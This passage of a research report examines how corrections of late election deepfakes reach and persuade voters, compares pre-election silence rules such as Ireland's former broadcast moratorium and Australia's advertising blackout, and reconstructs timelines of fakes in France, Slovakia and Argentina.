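The studies also followed single posts, although a fake often circulates in many copies. Since Slaughter and colleagues collected their data, X has begun automatically attaching a note to other posts that contain the same image or link. That helps with copies on X, but not with those shared elsewhere, such as a voice clip in a family chat.

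Community Notes may work better than average on fakes. Notes that cited altered media as the problem were associated with some of the largest falls in reposts, and notes had more effect on posts with pictures or video than on text posts. But Chuai and colleagues found that notes worked less well on political posts, where they cut reposts by 57.8 per cent, compared with 63.6 per cent on other posts. Notes also had less effect on posts from verified and widely followed accounts.

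### What people believe after a correction

People who read a correction usually believe the false claim less, but the claim may still influence their judgement even after they accept that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

One explanation, set out in the review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior*, is that people try to form a complete account of why something happened. A correction that removes part of the account without replacing it leaves a gap, and many people prefer a complete but wrong story to an incomplete one. If a correction says only that the recording is fake, listeners may still wonder why the hospital came up at all. A better correction would also explain how the recording was made, for instance by cloning the voice from a radio interview, and say that the candidate was at a school meeting at the supposed time. But reporters need longer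 to establish all that, so the more persuasive correction arrives later.

The order in which people see the lie and the correction matters too. In two experiments, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it and some just after they rated it, and a control group saw none. A week later everyone rated the headlines again without tags. People who had seen tags afterwards made 25.3 per cent fewer mistakes than the control group, and those who had seen them alongside made 8.6 per cent fewer. Tags shown beforehand made almost no difference, with 6.6 per cent more mistakes in one experiment and 5.7 per cent fewer in the other.

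This finding is encouraging for late corrections, but only modestly. The tags appeared seconds after the headline rather than the next morning, and they were impossible to miss. For false headlines alone, tags shown afterwards did not work significantly better than tags shown alongside. The advantage came mostly from true headlines, which people trusted more once a tag had confirmed them.

Brashier and colleagues think the tag works like a teacher marking an answer, since people remember feedback better after they have committed to an answer. They suggest that a longer delay might even help, because delayed feedback sometimes teaches better than immediate feedback. The mental-model explanation implies that delay would make a lie harder to correct, because someone who has spent the evening arguing with friends about why the candidate sold the hospital has built a fuller account around it.

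### When people know the video is a deepfake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made their own fakes so that no participant could have seen them before. One showed a fictional local official, secretly filmed in a bar, admitting he had taken a bribe. Another showed a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others in the bribery experiment read only a reminder that deepfakes exist. The table gives the share who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

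| Warning before the deepfake | Bribe | Eating meat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| General reminder | 62.5% | not tested |
| Specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |

The figure was 10.4 per cent in a control group that watched the bribery video with a slot machine drowning out the incriminating words. The specific warning therefore removed only about half of the video's effect. Among people who said they believed the video was a deepfake, 44.7 per cent still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty.

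The groups were small, with 34 people receiving the specific warning in the bribery experiment. The set-up may also exaggerate the effect. The official was invented and the video was almost the only information about him, so a participant might reasonably have treated it as a clue in a story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Voters know more about most real candidates, though perhaps not about a first-time candidate for mayor.

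Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two larger experiments with 1,250 people in each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and some then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A specific warning again reduced the video's effect on judgements of guilt without removing it. When the researchers also introduced the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions, the two measures together cut the effect by roughly half. People want to know who caused an unsolved accident, and the warning didn't offer a different culprit. Participants saw the warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds, which is more attention than most labels get.

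*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people on fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in sex, corruption and prejudice scandals. Both crude and sophisticated fakes damaged the politician's reputation and made people less inclined to vote for them. A journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it. Fact-checks may work better than one-line labels because they can explain what happened, though Dan didn't test the two against each other.

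Point-by-point fact-checks shown immediately after a deepfake further reduced belief in it but did not restore the targeted politicians' reputations in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Michael Hameleers and his colleagues showed more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake made the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, most viewers doubted the deepfakes but still thought less of the politicians afterwards, and the drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters.

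These results are easier to reconcile if belief and liking are separate. A correction addresses the false claim but may not change how voters feel about the candidate. A voter can accept by midnight that the candidate never promised the hospital to a developer and still feel a little uneasy about the candidate at the polling station.

The most effective correction on record may be one from researchers who made the fakes themselves. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) describes homemade deepfakes that planted false memories of invented political scandals. After the experiment, the researchers told participants that the scandals were false, and a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. The researchers could explain exactly how and why they made the fakes, which no one can do for voters who see an anonymous clip.

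The reputational damage to Pelosi and to the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma had largely faded by the end of the week. That would help a candidate well before an election, but not one whose voters go to the polls the next morning. A correction that works only briefly, however, may be enough just before a vote. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* describes an experiment in which warnings on false headlines helped for a short while before partisan bias returned.

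A mistaken warning can make people doubt a genuine video. Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants that a genuine video of the bribery confession was a deepfake, and the share who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. A guilty candidate who calls a real recording fake at 21:31 can therefore expect some people, particularly supporters, to believe the claim. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), people often mistook authentic videos of scandals involving their own party's politicians for deepfakes.

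### How many people ever see the correction

In most of these experiments, everyone who was meant to see the correction saw it. Outside the laboratory, the results apply only to the extent that people who saw the lie also see the correction.

On X, the gap lasts at least until a note appears. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, the average noted post had about 2.7 million views, roughly 1.7 million of them before the note appeared. Those viewers saw the lie without the correction unless they returned to the post or heard the truth elsewhere. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites research in which notes became visible after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement had occurred.

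Only 9 to 17 per cent of posts with a proposed note have displayed one, depending on the sample. If posts with and without displayed notes had equal audiences, about 3 to 6 in every 100 views of all these posts would have included a correction. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because popular posts are more likely to get notes and some posts without notes were accurate.

Notes can also disappear after they are displayed. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2 per cent of displayed notes later lost their helpful status and were removed from view. The 2024 study, which all three also worked on, had described displayed notes as mostly stable. Once a note is public, many more contributors rate it, and those whose views differ from the note-writer's increasingly mark it down. Notes on political posts and on posts by influential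 accounts were more likely to disappear. Anyone who opens the post after that sees the lie without its correction, and may take the missing note as a sign that the post is true, which psychologists call the implied truth effect.

Corrections published elsewhere depend on people finding them. A 2017 study, which Chuai and colleagues cite, found that more than half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking website. That figure overstates the problem, because people also see fact-checks in newspapers, on television and in platforms' labels. But fact-checks take time to appear. During the 2022 US midterms, the median fact-check from a professional organisation came four days after the false story began, according to research that Laprevotte cites.

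A correction's effect depends on how many people see it and how many of those it persuades. By 08:00, 200,000 people had heard the hospital clip and 30,000 of them had seen the article. Suppose they reacted like the participants in the bribery experiment, so that 86.5 per cent of those who heard only the clip believed the worst, compared with 47.1 per cent of those who also saw the correction. The article would then have changed the minds of about 12,000 of the 173,000 people who would otherwise have believed the worst, or 7 per cent. If it had persuaded every reader, as Dan's fact-checks sometimes did, the figure would be 15 per cent. Reaching 60,000 people instead of 30,000 would double either result.

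## What do pre-election silence rules forbid, and why did Ireland abandon its own?

Most people who heard the hospital clip never saw the newspaper's article. If the local radio station had led its breakfast news with the correction, many more might have learned the truth before they voted. Until November 2024, a station in Ireland could not have done that, because the media regulator had told broadcasters to stop discussing election issues at 14:00 on the day before a vote. Many democracies have similar silence periods, but they differ on whom the rules should bind and what they should cover.

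Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, gave several reasons for pre-election silence rules in its *Consultation Document* (2024). A pause gives voters time to think without pressure from campaigners and presenters. It helps give everyone the same information, whether they vote at breakfast or just before the polls close. It also makes it harder to spread claims that nobody can check in time.

These aims can conflict. A correction broadcast at noon on polling day helps people who vote in the evening but not those who voted in the morning. But even without a correction, people who saw the lie online are already voting on different information from those who didn't.

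Bans on publishing opinion polls have another justification, which is that even an accurate poll may lead some people to stay home or switch candidates. Researchers disagree about whether polls help the leader or the underdog.

### How the rules differ

The regulator compared 31 jurisdictions, namely the 27 EU countries, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia.

| Restriction | Number | Jurisdictions |
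|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Netherlands, Sweden, United States |
| Silence of about 24 hours | 9 | Croatia, Cyprus, France, Greece, Latvia, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania |
| Opinion polls only | 5 | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Hungary, Luxembourg, Slovenia |
| Unusually strict or long in some respect | 6 | Australia, Cyprus, France, Italy, Slovakia, Spain |

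The counts are approximate. Cyprus and France appear twice, and the regulator described Ireland, the United Kingdom and Canada separately. The regulator listed Lithuania and the Netherlands as having no restriction, but it also quoted a European Parliament briefing that lists both as restricting canvassing. That briefing covers only European elections, and the regulator assumed that countries treat their national elections similarly.

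Slovakia has one of the strictest rules, a 48-hour ban on publishing a wide range of material, including information about candidates. A longer ban does not always cover more. Italy bans publishing opinion polls for 15 days but political propaganda for only one. Poland's silence lasts about a day but also covers meetings, rallies and demonstrations. Australia's lasts about three days but covers only paid political advertising on television and radio. In the United Kingdom, broadcasters must stop discussing and analysing the election when polling stations open, but candidates, newspapers and websites may continue.

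Ireland's rule, known as the broadcast moratorium, was slightly shorter than average but covered more kinds of speech. Stations could not discuss election issues or the merits of candidates, even in repeats or newspaper reviews. They could still cover unrelated news, announce polling hours and show party leaders voting. The rule did not apply to newspapers or websites. Unusually, it was regulatory guidance rather than an act of parliament.

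Very few of the 31 jurisdictions try to enforce silence on social media. Coimisiún na Meán found that in those that do, compliance is low and enforcement generally weak. Enforcement can also catch trivial remarks. A Slovenian court convicted someone for writing "Great interview! Worth reading!" on Facebook, but the country's Supreme Court overturned the judgment in 2016, ruling that not every opinion is propaganda.

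In 2014, Canada repealed one of its bans, a rule against announcing results in regions where people were still voting. The Supreme Court had upheld the rule, but Parliament apparently dropped it because social media had made it impossible to enforce.

### Mills v. Alabama

On 6 November 1962 the people of Birmingham, Alabama, voted on whether to replace their city commission with a mayor and council. That day James E. Mills, editor of the Birmingham Post-Herald, published an editorial in the paper urging them to vote for the change. The authorities later arrested him under a state law that made it a crime to electioneer on election day.

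Alabama's highest court upheld the law, reasoning that it protected the public from last-minute charges and propaganda that nobody could answer or check until the election was over. That is still the main argument for a silence period, and it is stronger for a cloned voice than for a newspaper editorial.

In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that no test of reasonableness could save a law that made it a crime for an editor to urge people to vote one way or another. He added that Alabama's defence had a "fatal flaw" because the law let people make any charge until the last minute of the day before the vote, then made it a crime to answer those charges on election day, "the only time they can be effectively answered".

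Mills's editorial raised difficulties for both sides. It attacked the mayor's plan, apparently announced on the eve of the vote, to stop city employees from talking to reporters. Mills was therefore responding to late news, as Black thought editors should be free to do. But he was also making a last-minute charge, and the mayor could hardly have replied in print before the polls closed.

The law affected newspapers even though no court had convicted Mills. Two press associations told the justices that Alabama's newspapers had published no editorial comment on election day since November 1962. Some other states were slow to change their laws. In 1999 a state senator gave a North Dakota committee a copy of the judgment and said the state's ban on election-day electioneering was unconstitutional, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *1999 House Standing Committee Minutes* (1999).

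Black objected that Alabama let people make charges on Monday but not answer them on Tuesday. A rule that binds only broadcasters creates a similar imbalance between media. Someone can post a fake online at any hour of the silence period, and the stations that might expose it have to ignore it.

### When a broadcast correction does harm

Silence has one clear advantage over an on-air correction, which would tell many listeners about a lie they had not heard. In a survey for the regulator, 58 per cent of people aged 55 and over named television or radio as their most important source of election news. Some of them might never come across a clip circulating in group chats unless a broadcaster mentioned it.

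The bribery experiment, in which a specific warning removed only about half of the deepfake's effect, allows a rough estimate of the trade-off. Suppose a radio station plays the hospital clip with a clear statement that it is fake, and its listeners react like the participants. The number who believe the clip's claim would fall by about 39 for every 100 listeners who had already heard it and rise by about 37 for every 100 who hadn't. The broadcast would therefore mislead more listeners than it corrected unless at least about 48 per cent of them had already heard the clip.

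A station can do better by reporting the correction without playing the clip. If that created only a quarter as much new suspicion, the broadcast would do more good than harm once about 19 per cent of listeners had heard the fake. The quarter is a guess, and participants in the experiment saw the warnings before the video, not after it. Still, the calculation suggests that a broadcaster should ignore an obscure fake and correct a widely shared one, which a blanket silence rule would forbid.

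### Ireland's review

Irish regulators introduced the moratorium in the 1990s, and it originally covered the whole day before the vote. After broadcasters objected, it began at 14:00 from the 2011 general election, according to The Irish Times' *Coimisiún na Meán ‘finalising’ decision on future of broadcast moratorium*.

Pressure to remove Ireland's silence rule grew after the March 2024 referendums on family and care, when a website published leaked government legal advice just after the silence began. The Electoral Commission, which oversees Irish votes, called the rule "anomalous and open to potential exploitation" and recommended abolishing it. In May, Darragh O'Brien, the minister responsible for elections, warned the regulator that a targeted misinformation campaign on social media in the final hours could "only be met with silence from the broadcast media".

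The regulator opened a public consultation on 7 August with five options. It could keep the moratorium, change its length, narrow it to certain material such as opinion polls, replace it with a duty to take particular care, or abolish it and rely on the existing code on fairness. The regulator had no legal power to extend the moratorium to newspapers and online media.

The polling company Ipsos B&A had surveyed about 1,000 adults for the regulator in June, just after local and European elections. It found that 52 per cent thought the rule ineffective and 40 per cent thought it effective. But only 32 per cent wanted to remove it, while 41 per cent wanted to keep it as it was and 23 per cent wanted it to apply only while the polls were open.

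These answers do not necessarily conflict, because the interviewers asked whether the rule was effective "in restricting coverage". Someone who had seen plenty of election news online could reasonably say no and still value a quiet day on radio and television. Among people who wanted to keep some restriction, the most popular reason was that voters had already made up their minds by then (27 per cent), which is a weak argument for a restriction. Another 22 per cent said last-minute information could influence decisions, and 21 per cent said people needed time and space.

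Many voters decide late. In the March referendums, 28 per cent of voters on one question and 30 per cent on the other said they had decided the day before, on polling day or at the polling station. Coimisiún na Meán concluded that nearly 30 per cent had made up their minds under the moratorium, but that is a little too high, because some of those who decided the day before must have done so before it began at 14:00. In the June elections, 20 per cent of local voters and 28 per cent of European voters decided on the day itself. Both a late lie and a late correction could reach all of these people while they were still undecided.

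Every broadcaster that replied wanted the moratorium to end. RTÉ, the public broadcaster, thought it "entirely anomalous" that its website could report a breaking story about disinformation when its television and radio services could not. RTÉ had nevertheless chosen to observe the moratorium online too. Kevin O'Mahony, who ran the newsroom of two Dublin radio stations, complained that people accused broadcasters of ignoring stories they were not allowed to mention. Broadcasters had a commercial interest in competing freely with websites, but the Electoral Commission, which had no such interest, had also concluded that the moratorium should end.

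### The case for keeping silence

Coimisiún na Meán's *Responses to Broadcast Moratorium Consultation 2024* (2024) includes arguments for keeping the moratorium. One member of the public wrote that voters deserved a day of peace to think and to talk to family and friends. Others did not trust RTÉ to decide which late claims were false. One cited the broadcaster's €725 million in government funding and feared that it would hastily label opposition views as misinformation.

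That fear holds even if RTÉ is unbiased, because ending the silence gives editors more influence in the hours when a mistake is hardest to correct. The Oregon newsroom announced a deepfake on weak evidence in October. If a national broadcaster made the same mistake on the eve of a vote, it could clear a candidate who had really said the words, and its audience would trust it more than an anonymous account.

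A parliamentary committee that oversees the media also saw value in a pause, but wanted it to cover all media, including social media, and asked the regulator to study how that might work. If the only choice was to keep or abolish the broadcasting rule, the committee preferred abolition until a fair rule became enforceable. The Labour Party favoured replacing the moratorium with a duty of care, but argued that broadcasters should not raise new issues that they could not fairly resolve in the time left.

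The Public Relations Institute of Ireland proposed a compromise in which the regulator would shorten or loosen the silence, and stations could report facts and answer false stories while it lasted. This would meet Black's objection by letting broadcasters answer a late charge, and would still spare voters a final day of debate. But stations would have to decide what counted as an answer, and an interview in which a candidate denies selling the hospital site can easily become one about hospital policy.

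### The duty that replaced the moratorium

On 1 November 2024 the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, abolished the moratorium and chose the duty of care instead. In its *Response to Consultation and Decision Paper* (2024), it accepted that silence reduces the reach of late and misleading claims but also prevents broadcasters from rebutting them. It gave more weight to the rebuttals because the public trusts broadcasters and their reports also circulate online. It also concluded that a broadcasting rule could no longer give voters a period of reflection while online news and social media continued as usual, so the restriction on free speech was no longer justified.

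The regulator still recognised the danger of late releases. It cited the leak of Emmanuel Macron's campaign emails minutes before France's silence period began in 2017 and the leak of the Irish legal advice, though it had no evidence that the Irish leak changed the result.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Guidelines in Respect of Coverage of Elections* (2024) introduced the new duty for the November 2024 general election. The regulator told stations to take additional care with information that seemed intended or likely to mislead, and to consider ignoring it or covering it only to correct it. The duty runs from 07:00 on the day before the vote until the polls close, usually at 22:00 the next day. That is 39 hours, seven more than the moratorium lasted.

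Coimisiún na Meán's *Guidelines in Respect of Coverage of Electoral Events* (2025), which took effect before that year's presidential election, give broadcasters more choices. They apply to new information that seems meant to mislead voters, or that might mislead them because nobody can verify it in time. A station may:

- leave the story out if it is not confident of reporting it fairly
- cover it specifically to correct misconceptions
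- cover it with fact-checking and context
- wait until it can verify the information

The regulator suggests precautions such as a special editorial review, having fact-checkers available, and screening live callers or using recorded interviews. Broadcasters should try to keep AI-generated audio and video from getting on air and misleading people. Contributors must not make false claims about how the vote works, such as when polls open or how ballots are counted. While the polls are open, stations may not discuss opinion polls or speculate about the result.

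Under these rules, a producer who heard about the hospital clip at 21:30 could wait for the audio specialist's opinion at 00:30 and broadcast the correction at 07:00, an hour before the polls opened. The moratorium would have barred the morning news from mentioning it.

The Law Society, which represents Irish solicitors, had asked for a rule requiring broadcasters to debunk viral misinformation in the last days before a vote, but the regulator left editors free not to cover it. A station with a small newsroom may find it safest to say nothing, so a late lie can still go unanswered on air.

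Under the guidelines, broadcasters should also be suspicious of late releases, even true ones. If someone could reasonably have released information earlier but seems to have held it back for the final hours, a broadcaster should normally treat it as intended or likely to mislead. This makes it harder to ambush a candidate with an old document, but it could also count against a source who leaked a genuine one late out of fear. Stations may still report the story, with additional care.

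The duty does not apply to newspapers, social media or video on demand. Anyone who objects to a broadcast must complain to the broadcaster before going to the regulator, so a ruling would almost certainly come after the vote.

### Australia's advertising blackout

Australia has come close to abolishing its rule but has kept it. Since 1983, commercial broadcasters have had to stop showing election advertisements at the end of the Wednesday before a Saturday vote. The same ban covers radio, subscription television and the public broadcaster SBS, but not newspapers, billboards or websites.

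Under the blackout, an Australian station could still have reported on the hospital clip, because the rule doesn't cover news. But the candidate could not have bought airtime to deny it, while whoever made the clip could still have paid to promote it online.

Several parliamentary reviews have criticised this imbalance. After the 2022 election, the committee responsible recommended ending the blackout if Australia also introduced truth in political advertising laws. The Australian Government (2025) supported that recommendation. It had already introduced a bill in 2024 to remove the blackout and ban misleading electoral advertising, including deepfakes, but the bill did not pass before the 2025 election.

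The blackout was still in force in April 2026, according to Free TV Australia's *Parliamentary Inquiry into the 2025 Federal Election* (2026). Free TV Australia represents the commercial television companies, which lose advertising money to online platforms during the blackout. It wants the rule removed at once and opposes tying its removal to any truth-in-advertising law that would put broadcasters at legal risk.

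Free TV Australia also argues that early voting has made a cooling-off period obsolete. The share of enrolled voters who voted early at polling centres rose from 29.1 per cent in 2019 to 37.5 per cent in 2025. These figures include people who voted on the Thursday or Friday, after the blackout had begun, so they overstate how many voted before it. But the trend weakens any rule that covers only the last few days.

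Parliament's inquiry into the 2025 election continued after its interim report. The committee wanted more work on generative AI in electoral material and planned to publish its final report in November 2026, according to The Southern Wire (2026).

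## What happened when fakes appeared in the last days before a vote?

A few real cases left enough timestamps to compare with the hospital clip's timetable. Fakes or leaks reached voters during or just before a silence period in France in 2017, in Slovakia in 2023 and twice in Argentina in 2025. No silence period applied in the United States, where New Hampshire voters received calls using a cloned voice in 2024, or in Ireland, which had dropped its rule a year before its 2025 presidential election. Courts log their decisions to the minute, but people rarely record when someone first noticed a fake.

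### France, May 2017

The best-known release timed around a silence period was mostly genuine. On the evening of Friday 5 May 2017, two days before the presidential run-off between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, someone posted gigabytes of emails and documents stolen from Macron's campaign. Twitter users were sharing the files by about 21:00, and campaigning had to stop at midnight. A few minutes before the deadline, the campaign confirmed the theft and said whoever released the files had mixed forgeries with real documents.

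The campaign replied minutes before the silence began, about three hours after the files started to spread, though people often mistakenly describe the leak itself as coming that late. The reply could not settle much. Most of the documents were real, so nobody could honestly call the whole leak false, and sorting the forgeries from thousands of ordinary emails would have taken far longer than the 32 hours left before polls opened on Sunday.

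On Saturday the commission that oversees French presidential campaigns asked the media not to publish the contents of the leaked files. Le Monde said it would hold its reporting on them until after the vote. The silence rule kept Macron's team from arguing about particular documents and Le Pen's from campaigning on them. This is roughly the result that supporters of silence rules hope for when nobody can check a leak in time, but the rule did not stop accounts abroad from sharing the files all weekend.

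### Slovakia, September 2023

Slovaks voted on Saturday 30 September 2023. Two days earlier, a recording of just over two minutes began to circulate in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N, seemed to be planning to rig the election by buying Roma votes, manipulating the count and bribing journalists. The conversation never took place. The clip's maker laid cloned voices over a still picture of the two and added subtitles because the sound was poor. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reconstructed most of the timetable in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*.

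| Thursday 28 September | Event |
|---|---|
| After 10:00 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwards it to his public Telegram channel |
| About 15:00 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on two Facebook accounts |
| 15:45 | The news agency AFP, which checks facts for Meta in Slovakia, starts work on it |
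| About 16:00 | Police publish a general warning about AI fakes |
| Just before 22:00 | AFP publishes its finding that the conversation is not authentic |

Harabin had forwarded the clip from a hidden private account, so nobody could trace it further back. But if the metadata is genuine, the clip had circulated for at most about two hours before he shared it.

AFP's article appeared a little under ten hours after the Telegram post and seven hours after Marček's. It is the earliest correction that has a known time and names the recording, but it may not have been the first. According to the International Press Institute's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*, both people in the recording denied it immediately, but the article gives no time. Tódová remembered it differently in The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023). She said that a fan had sent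 her the clip the day before the election, which would have been Friday, and that at first she thought nobody could possibly believe it.

The agency's fact-checker, Robert Barca, needed more than six hours because he knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-made audio. He consulted specialists in technology and hybrid threats, and pointed readers to passages with unnatural intonation. His expert contacts had tipped him off about the posts, which Meta hadn't flagged to him.

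The Dial reports that, under the silence rule, neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the clip, and the authorities could say only that it concerned the chairman of one of the parties. The police told people to "be advised of fake videos and recordings generated using artificial intelligence". A voter who had just heard what sounded like Šimečka buying votes had no particular reason to connect that warning to the clip.

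The rule was evidently looser in practice than that description suggests. AFP published a specific correction during the silence, and the foreign ministry publicly protested against a Russian intelligence statement accusing the United States of trying to install Šimečka's party. AFP finished its check after Thursday's main evening news, 33 hours before polls opened at 07:00 on Saturday. The rule probably did the clearest harm on Friday, when broadcasters could otherwise have covered the finding all day.

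The timing of the platforms' response is less certain. Slovakia's media regulator judged the recording a forgery and asked Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok to block or label it. The Dial reports that the request came about three hours after the clip surfaced, and that TikTok acted first, in the early afternoon. Because the clip surfaced at noon, those times are hard to reconcile unless TikTok acted on Friday. Meta began blocking posts late in the evening.

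Meta's policy on manipulated media at that time covered video that AI had altered to make people appear to say words they had not said, but not audio. The Slovak clip combined fake voices with an ordinary photograph, so Meta had to rely on its fact-checking programme. Under that programme, AFP rated individual posts as false and attached a link to its article, so the label had to wait for the article. In early 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urged the company to extend the policy to audio.

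The fake spread mainly on Facebook. Barca counted more than 100,000 views there and another 30,000 from a single Instagram post. Marček's two posts accounted for about 50,000 of the views and 3,236 reshares, while Harabin's Telegram post had about 13,000 views. These figures do not include closed groups or chain emails, some of which included a transcript. Daniel Milo, who ran the interior ministry's centre against hybrid threats, said his team could see only the tip of the iceberg. Marček still had the video on his profile in November.

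Accounts also differ on when the Russian statement appeared. According to Kőváry Sólymos, Russia's state news agency carried the intelligence statement at 11:43, before Harabin shared the clip, but The Dial places it two hours after he did. If the earlier time is right, the statement was not a reaction to Harabin's post. It could still have been part of a shared plan, or a coincidence, and Milo said his centre could not prove a connection.

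### Buenos Aires, May 2025

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the city of Buenos Aires voted to fill 30 seats in its legislature. Two right-wing parties were competing for many of the same voters. Silvia Lospennato led the list for PRO, the party of former president Mauricio Macri, and Manuel Adorni, President Javier Milei's spokesman, led the list for Milei's party, La Libertad Avanza. Campaign silence had been in force since Friday.

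On Saturday, a video of just over a minute appeared on X in which Macri seemed to announce that he was withdrawing Lospennato to stop the left-wing Peronists from winning, and asked people to vote for Adorni. Hours later, a second fake showed Lospennato herself stepping down. The AI Incident Database's *Libertarian accounts spread fake news and a fake video of Mauricio Macri* (2025), a translated report from the newspaper La Nación, describes two more forgeries that backed up the videos. One was a fake La Nación article with a real reporter's byline, posted by an account with 18 followers and then reposted by a much larger one. The other was a fake screenshot from the newspaper's television channel.

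Most of the times in the table below come from the city's electoral court, the Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires, in *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday, end of the afternoon | Accounts that support Milei start sharing the Macri video |
| 22:14 | Macri denies it on X |
| 22:57 | Lawyers for Lospennato's alliance complain to the court |
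| Sunday, 02:49 | The three judges have signed an order telling X to delete the posts |
| Two hours after notice | X's deadline |
| 08:00 | Polls open |

The time the video first appeared is uncertain. El Cronista, a business newspaper, puts it at the very end of Saturday afternoon, while the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (2025) describes the video circulating that night. The time of the denial is firmer, because X encodes the posting time in each post's ID number, and the ID of the denial that the judges cited corresponds to 22:14. The correction lag was a little over four hours if the video went up at about 18:00, and shorter if it went up after dark.

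In the middle of a Saturday night, the judges then took less than four hours to find the video false, to the preliminary standard that an urgent order requires, and to confirm that Lospennato's candidacy still stood. AFP took more than six hours to judge the video false. The judges had an easier question because the video's central claim was that a candidate had withdrawn, and the court keeps the record of candidates. It held no resignation from Lospennato, and Macri's own denial settled the rest, so no expert had to analyse the voice.

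X had two hours to delete the posts after receiving notice, but the judges left it to the complainants to write and deliver that notice. For the deadline to pass before polls opened, the complainants had to reach X by 06:00 on a Sunday. The order also covered only the posts they had identified. A court official had certified copies on nine accounts, and anyone could upload another copy.

It is unclear whether X complied. The judges signed their order before the company had received anything, so the order can't show what X did. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls* describes a separate request from prosecutors, who asked X's San Francisco office to delete the video and preserve the users' IP addresses, but reports no response from the company.

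The model of lateness, which uses a half-life of 6.25 hours for reposts on X, can estimate the most that full compliance could have achieved. If the video went up at 18:00, the lawyers delivered the notice by 03:00 and X deleted every copy at 05:00, about 70 per cent of the sharing would already have happened. Deletion would have prevented about 8 per cent of all sharing by the time polls opened and about 23 per cent by the time they closed at 18:00. The last two figures are probably a little low, because the model ignores the overnight lull in sharing. They still suggest that Macri's denial, which came more than four and a half hours before the order, had the better chance of reaching people in time.

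Estimates of the audience differ by a factor of 28. Six opposition members of Argentina's lower house, citing La Nación, put it at more than 14 million views in a bill to ban such fakes, *Prevención contra la desinformación electoral con inteligencia artificial* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina, 2025). Lawand's comparison of Argentine and Brazilian law, *Inteligencia artificial y propaganda electoral digital* (2026), gives 500,000. The larger figure may combine views of many copies, and the smaller one may cover a single post. Lawand's figure also needs some caution because he writes that the case took days to resolve, which the times on the judges' signatures contradict. The city had about 2.5 million eligible voters, so 14 million views must include repeat viewings and many people who could not vote there.

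The silence rule did not prevent responses to the video. Macri and Lospennato both denounced it on X on Saturday, and PRO's leaders held a press conference in a café on Sunday morning. Newspapers named the people in the video and the accounts that had shared it. According to La Nación's *Patricia Bullrich respaldó a LLA tras el video falso*, Macri also complained at the press conference about an earlier fake. On Saturday morning, as storms flooded the suburbs, people had circulated 15-year-old footage of floods in the city.

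The pre-election silence rule also did not deter the people who spread the video. The complainants cited the breach of silence among their grounds, but the judges ordered the video removed because of its false claim about the candidacy. Milei's party denied involvement. After voting, Milei called Macri a crybaby, and Adorni pointed out that fakes of other parties' candidates, including himself, had also circulated. According to El Cronista, the accounts that had shared the video were by then treating it as a joke.

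### Argentina again, October 2025

Argentina had five months to prepare before its national legislative elections of 26 October. On 4 August Andrés Gil Domínguez, a constitutional lawyer, asked a court to order the government to arrange the rapid removal and labelling of deepfakes. The government replied on 20 August that it had no power to do so and that too little time remained, although the vote was 67 days away. A federal prosecutor supported the lawyer on 29 September but recommended modest measures, which González (2025) sets out in *Gil Dominguez, Andres c/ Poder Ejecutivo Nacional*. They included reports on public awareness campaigns, a notice to platforms about Argentine election law and a suggestion that the government sign a voluntary code of conduct.

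A similar fake video then appeared, in which Macri seemed to break with Milei and asked people to vote "tomorrow" for a third party, Provincias Unidas, so whoever made it meant people to see it on the Saturday before the vote. PRO and Milei's party, rivals in May, were now allies, and the false endorsement hurt them both.

La Nación's *Mauricio Macri, otra vez víctima de un video electoral hecho con IA* (2025) carried the fact-check on voting day. The checkers, from a project that the fact-checking organisation Chequeado runs with AFP, had an easier task than Barca had in Slovakia. A reverse image search led them to the 2015 campaign advertisement that someone had given a new soundtrack, and an earlier fake of Macri in 2025 had used the same footage. Macri's teeth also changed shape during the video. Doubters could also find a genuine post from 22 October, four days before the vote, in which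 he appeared with his party's candidates and urged people to vote for the joint list.

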